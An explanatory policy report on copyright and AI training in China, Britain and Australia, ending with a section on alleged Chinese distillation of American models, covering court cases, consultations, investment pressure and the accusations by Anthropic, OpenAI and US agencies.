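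A shadow library should fail at the first step, because nearly everything in it is an unauthorised copy. The checks are much weaker for copyrighted articles on the open web. The standard forbids infringement in general terms, but to test compliance an assessor only reads the company's copyright policy, interviews the person responsible, tries out the service and looks for a complaints channel. For personal data, the assessor takes a sample in which every item must have the person's consent or another legal basis, but nobody has to check a sample of articles for their authors' permission.

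Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely. They compete mostly with domestic rivals, as did the American companies that copied books.

### A closed list of copyright exceptions

Article 24 of China's Copyright Law lists thirteen situations in which people may use a work without permission or payment. Chinese courts therefore have less freedom to allow new kinds of copying than American courts, which can find them to be fair use even if Congress never considered them. Mondaq's *Exploring Compliance Pathways For Intellectual Property In Large Model Training Data* concludes that training hardly fits any of the thirteen situations. China also lacks a text and data mining exception, which makes training on copyrighted works legally riskier,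 according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026).

The last of the thirteen entries covers any other situation provided for by a law or administrative regulation, so the government could permit training without changing the Copyright Law itself. Managing IP's *Training AI models and copyright challenges* notes that the law's implementing regulations were being revised, but that it was unclear whether the revision would deal with training.

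### Court cases over Ultraman and Medusa

The best-known Chinese cases concern images of cartoon characters. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, when users asked for them. The court found the pictures substantially similar to the original and awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, as Mendoza (2024) reported in *China court says AI broke copyright law in apparent world first*. The court did not rule on training; another company had supplied the image generator, according to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), three Chinese lawyers writing in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

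In a second Ultraman case, a Hangzhou company let users upload pictures and train a LoRA, a small add-on that makes an existing image model draw a particular character or style. Users made and shared Ultraman LoRAs, which the platform then used to produce Ultraman pictures reliably. The holder of the Chinese rights demanded 300,000 yuan and deletion of all related data. In September 2024 a court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan. An appeal court upheld the ruling in December.

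According to Mondaq's *Determining the Copyright Liability of Generative AI Service Providers*, a commentary in Chinese, the platform should have noticed the infringement because Ultraman is famous and the pictures appeared on its home page. It also earned money from memberships and had no prominent complaints channel. Once the rights holder sued, the platform quickly blocked words such as "Ultraman", which showed it could have done so earlier.

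To leave room for innovation, the Hangzhou court also favoured a lenient standard for collecting data and training models, and a strict one for what a model produces and how people use it. *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, a case note by the law firm CMS, calls this the first Chinese judgment to find that training complies with fair use. That reading is generous, since the court did not have to decide whether a developer may copy millions of works. Users had supplied the pictures, and the platform lost because of what it allowed them to publish.

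In November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai found that a user named Li had infringed copyright by copying images, training on them and making the results available. Li had used more than twenty images of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, to train two add-ons, which he published. Yang reports in *Is the AI Service Provider Liable?* that Li had to pay 30,000 yuan in damages and 20,000 yuan in costs. The court cleared the platform that hosted the add-ons because it had a complaints system, removed them promptly after the copyright owner sued and passed the complaint on to a foreign platform. An appeal court upheld the decision, according to MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026).

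Li wanted to reproduce one character for commercial purposes. A developer training a general model has a better argument, because it usually wants to learn from the works without reproducing them. The conditions for fair use that Ma and colleagues set out resemble the American factors, and include whether training aims to reproduce the original expression and whether it harms the work's market. Other courts need not follow the Hangzhou or Shanghai decision, since Chinese judgments do not normally bind later courts.

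The total sums in these cases are small, but the award per work is not far from the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay. Anthropic's total was much larger because a single class action combined many owners' claims. A way to combine claims would therefore be a greater financial risk to Chinese developers than higher awards per work.

### The Supreme People's Court leaves training open

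In March 2026 Li Jian, who heads the intellectual property division of the Supreme People's Court, said the court was drafting guidance on issues including whether training AI is fair use (Mondaq, *Supreme People's Court to Develop Judicial Rules on AI and Data Rights*, in Japanese). But the court left that question out of its first guidance on AI disputes, issued on 7 September. Li said opinions had differed widely and the court needed to understand the issue better (Liu 2026, *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI*).

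*Supreme Court Clarifies Rules for AI Intellectual Property Disputes* (An, 2026) summarises a commentary by court officials on the disagreement over whether to allow training. Supporters compared training to human learning. They argued that it does not interfere with the normal use of a work and usually does not reproduce it, and that asking many scattered owners for permission would cost too much and hold back AI. Opponents replied that models sometimes do reproduce works or generate competing ones. They also argued that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment, and that the existing exceptions do not cover training. The last objection is the hardest for a court to overcome because it concerns the wording of the statute rather than the merits of the policy.

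The guidance does burden developers in one respect. If a copyright owner shows that a model produced something substantially similar to a protected work, a developer that denies infringement must submit evidence of where its training data came from and how it trained the model. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) adds that courts may draw conclusions against a party that withholds evidence. Authors who sue in the United States can already obtain such records through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. However, a Chinese novelist whose book never shows up in a model's answers has no similar passage to show the court, so may never learn whether the developer copied the book.

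The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2026) give developers more freedom with personal data. Training on information that a person has lawfully made public generally does not infringe that person's rights, provided the use is reasonable and the person has not clearly refused. Developers still need consent if the use would significantly affect the person. This amounts to an opt-out rule for public personal data, but whether a similar rule applies to copyrighted works remains unanswered.

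As of December 2026, it is still unsettled in China whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. The country has no dedicated AI statute, and Chang Tsi & Partners see no consensus on whether it needs one. Developers increasingly argue that training is fair use, but a leading Chinese scholar argued in July that most training in the country fails the legal test, according to MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate*.

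### Pirated books and a Hollywood lawsuit

Chinese developers have used shadow libraries. DeepSeek disclosed in a March 2024 paper on its DeepSeek-VL model that it had taken about 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive. This disclosure is stronger evidence than a rival's accusation because the company volunteered it.

In January 2025, the anonymous operators of Anna's Archive, a pirate library, wrote that they had given about 30 companies, most of them Chinese, fast access to their collection. They said that most American companies that approached them had second thoughts once they realised the collection was illegal, whereas Chinese companies did not seem to mind. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and the operators have an interest in their conclusion that Western countries should relax copyright for the sake of national security. OpenAI made much the same argument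 two months later.

Chinese companies that serve American customers can still be sued in American courts. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California. They allege that its video generator, Hailuo AI, produces their characters on request and that the company copied their films to train it. If the studios win, they might not collect damages, since American judgments are hard to enforce in China, but the ruling could make it difficult for MiniMax to do business in the United States.

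### Lenient on data, strict on politics

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in 2024 that China's AI rules do very little to protect the public and mainly signal to companies and local officials that the government wants the industry to grow. This leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European competitors, but Zhang warned that it could leave regulators unprepared for serious accidents.

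The copyright cases fit this account fairly well. The Hangzhou court openly favoured leniency towards training, and none of the three disputes cost a defendant more than 50,000 yuan. The cases are weak evidence of how the government enforces its rules, though, because private copyright owners brought all three.

China regulates political content much more strictly than copyright. The national standard calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords covering political and discriminatory content, updated weekly, but no such list for copyright. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. It must also answer at least 95% of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot simply block the whole subject. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies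 with large numbers of questions, many of them about politics and Xi Jinping.

These controls also cost money and delay products, so China does give up some speed to enforce its rules. It enforces most strictly the rules that protect the Communist Party. Authors and people whose data is used benefit only where their interests coincide with the Party's.

### How far the American claim holds

The claim that Chinese developers may train on anything misdescribes Chinese law, which has a closed list of copyright exceptions. No national ruling has favoured developers there, while American developers can cite two decisions that training on books was fair use. The claim is more convincing as a description of enforcement. An American company that keeps pirated books risks a class action over hundreds of thousands of works, and no Chinese case so far has created a comparable risk.

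DeepSeek's use of Anna's Archive also supports the claim, but it does little to show that American companies were at a disadvantage, since Meta used the same collection and Anthropic used similar ones. If Chinese developers now have better access to books, it is mainly because lawsuits have made piracy expensive in the United States. A broad American copyright exception for training might not remove that difference, because it might not cover pirated copies.

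It is unclear how far rivalry with the United States explains China's leniency. When the Supreme People's Court presented its guidance, it spoke of supporting innovation and economic development and did not mention the United States. The arguments for allowing training were about the cost of licences, much like Google's arguments in Washington. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that fear of the other side makes regulators in both countries less ambitious. That may well be true of China, given Xi's call to "win superiority" in AI, but the court's stated reasons would apply even if China had no rival.

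## Copyright reform in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia want American companies to build data centres and develop AI models on their territory, and are not trying to overtake the United States or China. Both have considered loosening copyright to attract these companies. This is an example of regulatory competition, in which states change their rules to attract or favour companies in response to other states' rules. The British government proposed a copyright exception for AI training in December 2024 and dropped it as its preferred option in March 2026. The Australian government refused a similar exception in October 2025, but within a year its officials were consulting on plans that resembled the British proposal.

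Neither country has a broad defence like American fair use. Mondaq's *Australia's position on AI and copyright* explains that Australians may use a work without permission only for purposes listed in the Copyright Act, such as study, criticism, parody or reporting the news. Britain has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research, according to Mondaq's *UK Update On Copyright In The Age Of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. A company that wants to train a commercial model in either country therefore normally needs permission from the copyright owners.

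### Britain's four options

The British consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and offered four options. The table uses the example of a songwriter who puts a song on her website and does nothing else. It shows what a developer could do with her song under each option and what officials later expected to happen, according to the UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

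| Option | The developer and the song | Effects that officials expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0: leave the law alone | needs permission to train on it in Britain | more licensing, but little training of general-purpose models in Britain |
| 1: strengthen copyright | needs a licence, even to sell a model in Britain that it trained abroad | more income for creators, but some companies might delay or withhold their best models |
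| 2: broad exception | may train on it without asking or paying | the most growth for AI companies, but less reason to invest in creative work |
| 3: exception with opt-out | may train on it, because she has not objected | more attractive to AI companies than current law, but less so than option 2; unclear for creators |

The government preferred option 3, combined with a requirement for developers to disclose more about the works they use. Mondaq's *Unfinished Works* notes that this would have brought Britain roughly into line with the European Union.

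Option 3 would only have protected the songwriter if she had a practical way to object, and no agreed technical standard for doing so exists. Officials acknowledged that some web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, ignore the signals websites send them. A site that blocks a crawler may also disappear from search results, and the songwriter would then lose listeners. An objection under British law would have little effect if the developer trained its model in another country.

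### The campaign against the opt-out

The government received 11,520 responses, and only 3% supported its preferred option, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). This figure is a poor guide to public opinion, since most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many followed template letters. Some AI developers and researchers also objected, because they thought the option would still be stricter than the rules in other countries. Developers also predicted that many owners would opt out, leaving them with little extra data, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

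Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa led the public campaign, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). In February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released a silent album in protest. McCartney urged ministers to defend young songwriters and told the BBC, "You're supposed to protect us."

In mid-2025 the dispute reached the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of parliament. Its members tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to require developers to tell copyright owners more about the works they train on. The government defeated the amendment, but to get the bill passed it promised a report and an impact assessment within nine months. This forced ministers to say publicly what evidence they had for their own proposal.

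### What the government could not calculate

The UK government published both documents on 18 March 2026. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government wrote that an exception with opt-out was no longer its preferred option. It cited strong opposition, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the industry and in other countries' laws.

Officials estimated that the creative industries added £146 billion to the economy in 2024, nearly 6% of the total, compared with about £12 billion for the AI sector. The figures overlap because £62 billion of the creative total comes from software and computer services, which include many AI companies. Officials also estimated that the AI sector could contribute £20 billion to £90 billion in 2030, and that AI use across the economy could add £55 billion to £140 billion that year. They called the second estimate highly uncertain.

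None of these figures measures the effect of copyright law. Officials did not estimate in pounds what any of the four options would cost or bring in, and they did not recommend one. They knew little about the prices in licensing deals, which companies rarely publish, or about how developers would respond to a change in the law. The report also says it was uncertain whether reform would secure significant investment in AI, or how much the country would gain from that investment.

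Britain had little existing business to protect with a copyright exception. Officials knew of no frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, that a company had trained in a British data centre. Companies employ people in Britain to design such models, but design involves much less copying than training, so current copyright law does not stand in the way of most of those jobs.

### Britain after March 2026

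The government is still considering narrower exceptions, for example for research or uses in the public interest. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wants ministers to rule out any exception for commercial training. It regards the industry's request as an attempt to reduce the risk of lawsuits, not to clarify the law. Responding to the March announcement, Antony Walker of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, said that competitors were moving ahead and that Britain needed to resolve the matter.

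Oliver Howley, a lawyer who advises technology companies, makes the developers' case in Proskauer's *The UK’s Copyright Report*. A language model may learn from hundreds of billions of fragments of text from news sites, forums, books and academic papers. Howley argues that no company can identify and negotiate with all the copyright owners, and says that clients who tried found it immensely difficult even for a fraction of the material. This is a serious objection to individual licences but a weaker one to collective licences, in which an organisation sells permission on behalf of many owners.

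The work that ministers promised instead has gone slowly. They had planned to open a consultation in summer 2026 on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or face. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, asked when it would begin and, after a reorganisation of ministries, which minister was responsible for AI and copyright (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *AI and copyright*, 2026). The parliamentary page for Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, records that the petition sought a duty to disclose training data and that the government offered in August only to look at best practice. The Court of Appeal heard Getty Images' case against the developer Stability AI in November, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. British copyright law on training is still the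 same as it was before the consultation.

### Australia's refusal and Anthropic's offer

On 5 August 2025 the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the Australian government, suggested a new copyright exception for text and data mining. The exception would have joined the existing list of permitted purposes and covered AI training as well as other computer analysis. Artists objected strongly. In October Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out, and she said copyright law would not be weakened for AI, according to an interview transcript published by her office. By December the commission had changed its position. Its final report found no current justification for overhauling copyright to help AI, according to The Music's *ARIA Welcome Productivity Commission's Data Mining Findings*.

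The Australian government repeated on 1 April 2026 that it was not considering an exception, as the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) shows. In July, the press reported on a Treasury briefing note about a proposed US$15 billion investment by Anthropic, which the company had told the government was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". According to a commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic planned to secure 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity and make Australia its largest training base outside the United States.

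Anthropic's reason, according to the note, was that it wanted certainty about what it might owe copyright owners. It could negotiate with the large ones, but said that a "long tail" of small owners made it hard to find everyone and buy licences. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reported that Anthropic was willing to provide a pool of money in return for a simple system of deals. Josephine Johnston, who runs the licensing body Copyright Agency, objected that replacing copyright with a fund would make creators' income depend on future governments and the generosity of technology companies.

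*Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the governing Labor Party as split. On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared to side with creators. He said no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including over its price, and that "anything less is theft".

OpenAI applied similar pressure. Its vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, met officials in September and reportedly said that the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia while copyright remained a "gating problem", according to the technology magazine Information Age. *In defence of media copyright*, a Dubbo Photo News opinion article that strongly opposes a change, says another OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, had warned that copyright would determine whether AI companies invested billions in the country. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles denied that OpenAI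 had given the government an ultimatum.

Yet both companies were already planning to use Australian data centres. OpenAI had agreed in 2025 to become the first major customer of a new facility in western Sydney. Anthropic had signed a deal to lease part of a planned site in Queensland that still needed the local council's approval. Unless the law changes, Information Age expects Anthropic to use the site to run Claude for customers rather than to train new models. So if Australia keeps its copyright law, it risks losing only the part of these companies' investment that depends on training.

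### How the leaked options would treat a songwriter

In September 2026 the Attorney-General's Department showed copyright owners' groups slides titled "AI on Australian Terms". The slides leaked, and independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots in parliament. The slides contained two options.

An Australian songwriter in the same position as the British one puts a song online without technical protection and belongs to no collecting society, an organisation that licenses music and distributes the fees. Under current law, a company needs her permission to train on the song in Australia. She can refuse or name a price, and if she never replies, the company has to leave the song out. In practice, the company may never ask. The songwriters' society APRA AMCOS told a parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked it for a licence in four years.

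Under one of the leaked options, AI companies would pay a central body or make deals with collecting societies. A society could then grant access to work by everyone in its industry, including people who had never joined. A company could train on a song without contacting its writer. The writer would presumably be entitled to a share of the money, but others would have negotiated the price, and she might not know there was money to collect.

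The other option would give her nothing. Once a company had signed deals with a set number of copyright owners, it could train on all unprotected Australian material online without paying anyone else. It would probably approach record labels and large publishers first because they control the most material. Anthropic would therefore no longer need to deal with the long tail of smaller copyright owners.

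Under either option, the songwriter could keep her song out of training only by "digitally protecting" it. According to the slides, companies that ignored such an opt-out would face penalties. Unless she opted out first, neither option would give her the control over price that Albanese had promised in July. Information Age reported that the opposition's legal spokesperson, Michaelia Cash, argued that this was the same exception the government had refused in 2025, with an opt-out added. Rowland's office replied that it was still consulting on ways to give creators control and fair pay.

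Opting out may also be harder than it sounds. Anthropic asked for an opt-out system, but the public broadcaster SBS responded that companies routinely ignore or bypass robots.txt files (Stan, 2026, *ABC and SBS want AI firms to pay for news*). A robots.txt file also covers only the website it is on, not copies of the song elsewhere.

The problem is greater for some Aboriginal authors. Lilly Brown runs Magabala Books, an Aboriginal publisher that believes Meta copied 37 of its titles. She told the broadcaster NITV that English is the third, fourth or fifth language of some Magabala authors and that internet access can be difficult, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Indigenous creatives facing ‘double colonisation’ at the hands of AI* (2026). Australia is separately planning a law to protect Indigenous cultural knowledge, based on the principle of free, prior and informed consent. Brown argues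 that an opt-out system would undermine that law before it takes effect, because it would treat silence as consent.

### The position in December 2026

Australia has not changed its copyright law, and the government had not published a draft by early November. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents authors, musicians and publishers, wrote to Albanese on 2 November that ministers were considering three kinds of intervention. Two of them, quotas of deals and collective licences that extend to non-members, closely match the leaked options. The third is a statutory licence, which would let a company use any song for a set fee, and the songwriter could not refuse. The coalition argues that these plans would breach Australia's treaty obligations. A former chair of the Australian competition regulator has warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former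 ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). He wants companies and copyright owners to negotiate, with a court stepping in if necessary.

In late November, a joint committee of Australia's parliament published a report with 46 recommendations on AI. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants to make it easier for creators to be paid when companies train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for breaches. Companies should have to negotiate a commercial deal with any copyright owner they can easily identify and reach, and to account for their training data. The committee says creators must keep control of their work, but it does not expressly recommend that companies ask permission first. The report therefore leaves open whether companies need permission to use work whose owner is hard to find.

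Pocock, who sat on the committee, disagreed. He wants companies to have to ask permission, and proposes leaving copyright law unchanged for three years while owners enforce their existing rights.

The Australian government planned to publish draft AI bills by the end of the year for parliament to consider in 2027, according to UA.News' *Artists from Albanese's district oppose AI opt-out model*, a summary of a Guardian report. By 30 November Albanese had not said how the government would protect creators' rights, and Te Ao Māori News expected creators to wait months for clarity.

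### If training happens abroad anyway

Supporters of reform argue that a country that refuses it loses investment without protecting its artists. A developer can train a model abroad and sell it in Australia, so the country risks becoming a consumer of AI instead of a producer, as The Legal 500's *Australia's AI Copyright Challenges* (2026) warns. Most frontier training already takes place in countries such as the United States, where developers rely on fair use. If an American company has copied the songwriter's work there, she will have difficulty getting paid under Australian copyright law. A reform that includes payment might bring her some money, and the country would get the data centres.

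Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS, replies that investment conditional on a country rewriting its property law "is not investment". He accuses the companies of using their size to remove the duty to pay "one country at a time". On this view, once one country gives in, companies can put pressure on the others by threatening to move their training there. Polish record producers have joined the protest for a similar reason. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie muzyczne hity bezpłatną karmą AI w Australii?* reports that they fear that companies training in Australia could use Polish recordings too, and that other governments would follow Australia's example. Australian politicians have little reason to consider the Polish producers' losses.

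Ormston's first point is overstated, since companies always consider laws, taxes and wages when they decide where to build. The more serious problem is that songwriters and journalists would give up a right, while other people would benefit from Anthropic's spending on data centres.

National law cannot stop developers from training models abroad, but that does not establish how much a country would lose by refusing a copyright exception. British officials tried to estimate this and could not. Anthropic also asked for clarity, which a licence can provide as well as an exception can, though it would cost more. The songwriter's right may also become more valuable, because American courts are still deciding how far fair use extends. If they require licences, an Australian exception would let developers avoid them by training there. The British government gave similar uncertainty as a reason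 to wait.

### Why the two governments moved in opposite directions

Artists campaigned hard in Britain and Australia, and some were active in both. Elton John, for example, appealed to the Australian government in a video shown at the country's main music awards. The evidence was also similar. British officials could not show that a copyright exception would bring in much investment, and the Productivity Commission found the case for changing Australian law premature.

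The clearest difference between the two countries is that Australian ministers had a specific offer of US$15 billion from a named company, while British ministers were weighing a known industry against investment that might never come. In April 2026 the Australian government was still pointing to its refusal of October 2025, but by September its officials were presenting opt-outs. The timing suggests that the offer influenced them, but does not prove it. The government had already begun to discuss paid collective licences after the refusal, so only the opt-out was a clear departure.

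Each government's approach probably mattered as well. Britain announced its preferred option at the start, which gave opponents a specific proposal to fight, and the House of Lords then made ministers publish their evidence. Australian officials tested their options in confidence, and the public learned of them through a leak. The Australian plans also include some payment, so Australian ministers can deny that they are weakening copyright, which British ministers could not do.

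Rivalry between the United States and China played at most an indirect part in the copyright debates in Britain and Australia. It may be one reason American companies want so much computing power and why governments are eager to host it. But according to the Treasury note, Anthropic made its demand because it was uncertain what it might owe copyright owners, and an end to the rivalry would not remove that concern.

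## Chinese companies' distillation of American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI, Anthropic and three US security agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale without permission. American developers object to competitors training on their work, although they want to train on other people's work in the disputes over books and songs.

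### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. In the original technique, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces this technique to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. To continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. Training adjusts the student to minimize −Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's. The sum is smallest when q equals p for every word, so the student also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Oslo.

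Companies that sell access to a model usually return only its text. In that case p is 1 for the word the teacher wrote and 0 for all others, and the student simply learns to predict the teacher's answers. This is what most people now mean by distillation. A developer typically goes through four steps:

1. It collects questions that exercise the skill it wants, such as programming.
2. It has the teacher answer them, if possible with the reasoning written out.
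3. It throws away wrong or poor answers.
4. It trains the student on the rest.

Distillation can use a small number of examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and having another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV.

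A stronger teacher model can also score the student model's answers during reinforcement learning. The student generates many answers, and training reinforces the patterns that led to high-scoring ones. This lets the student learn from the teacher's scores without copying its answers.

Leading AI developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A company that owns both the teacher and student models needs nobody's permission. Distilling open-weight models, which anyone can download, is also normal if the licence allows it. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

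### Why it is a breach of contract but perhaps not theft

OpenAI places restrictions on using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids customers from training competing systems without permission. A company that violates these terms breaches its contract, but an American judgment against it would be hard to enforce in China, as with the studios' lawsuit against MiniMax.

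Copyright gives American developers little help against distillation. In the United States it protects what human authors create, and the Copyright Office does not register text that a machine wrote on its own. Anthropic therefore probably has no copyright in most of Claude's answers. Even if it did, a Chinese developer could argue that its model learned patterns from those answers, as Anthropic successfully argued about books.

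Trade secret law is less clear. An answer that any paying customer can obtain is hard to call a secret, and US law allows people to study a product to learn how it works. But the law treats misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, so a company that opens accounts under false names is in a weaker position. The developer's claim is strongest for a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps that companies such as OpenAI withhold from users. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, but US officials told their Chinese counterparts in July 2026 that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property.

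### The accusations from January 2025 to September 2026

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's models and appeared to have cost far less. OpenAI told the Financial Times that month that it had seen some evidence of distillation, and it began raising the matter privately with officials. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, later testified to Congress that a DeepSeek paper described how external data improved R1. This is weak evidence of distillation, because external data can come from many places. By then the web also contained plenty of text written with ChatGPT, which a developer could pick up without using an OpenAI account.

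On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of disguising its methods, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The same month, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to the security law publication Lawfare.

On 23 February, Anthropic gave much more detail, attributing over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, mostly about programming and the use of software tools, and Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive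 questions, such as questions about dissidents. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer users away from such subjects, and Chinese rules on political content give it good reason to do so.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and supports controls on chip exports to China. But it could see the account data, which it says matched individual researchers at DeepSeek and the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, though not what the companies did with the answers. Its evidence is strongest for MiniMax, because the timing fitted the company's published product plans and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

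In June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic's count of suspicious exchanges had reached nearly 200 million, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the pieces of words that models process,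 since late 2024. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, and that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement.

On 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described a campaign, under way since early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). In July, Moonshot had denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture.

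### Which DeepSeek models the advisory can be about

According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the general model R1 is based on. Most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The table shows which ones became available in time for each later version. It leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names of OpenAI products.

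| DeepSeek version | Release | Listed American models newly available by then |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3 update | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1 update | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

For the original R1, the claim can therefore cover only OpenAI's older models. Even the R1 update of May 2025 came six days after Claude Sonnet 4, which left almost no time to use the Claude model. The full list makes sense only if "V3" includes V3.2. But then the stated period is wrong, because Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025.

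The agencies may have merged evidence from several campaigns under DeepSeek's two best-known names. DeepSeek could still have distilled all twelve models at some point, but the list does not show that it needed Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 to build the model that surprised the industry in January 2025.

The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence. Moonshot could download it and learn from it without opening an account, so including it in a list of malicious extraction blurs the distinction between misuse and ordinary practice.

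### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns language and general knowledge by predicting huge amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, a figure that can be compared with the number of exchanges Anthropic counted.

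Anthropic has not published the length of the exchanges, so the table uses two assumed output lengths per exchange, 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) and 10,000 tokens, which would be more typical of long programming tasks.

| Exchanges with Claude | At 2,000 tokens each | At 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (DeepSeek, February 2026) | 0.3 billion tokens, or 0.002% of V3's pretraining | 1.5 billion, or 0.01% |
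| 16 million (three companies, February 2026) | 32 billion, or 0.2% | 160 billion, or 1.1% |
| 200 million (all suspected campaigns, September 2026) | 400 billion, or 2.7% | 2 trillion, or 13.5% |

Even if one company had received all 16 million answers, they would have been too few to replace its pretraining data, but post-training needs far less data. DeepSeek reported fine-tuning V3 on about 1.5 million examples, so 150,000 exchanges would be a tenth as many, and MiniMax's 13 million almost nine times as many. Not every exchange becomes a training example, but these numbers are large enough to matter for post-training.

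Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, similarly told VOA that he expected measures against distillation to affect post-training, and therefore intermediate releases, while limits on computing power would hit the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. The division is not perfect. Beren (2026) argues in the blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that text from leading models is especially useful for giving a model its first ability to reason, and that developers can add it before pretraining has finished.

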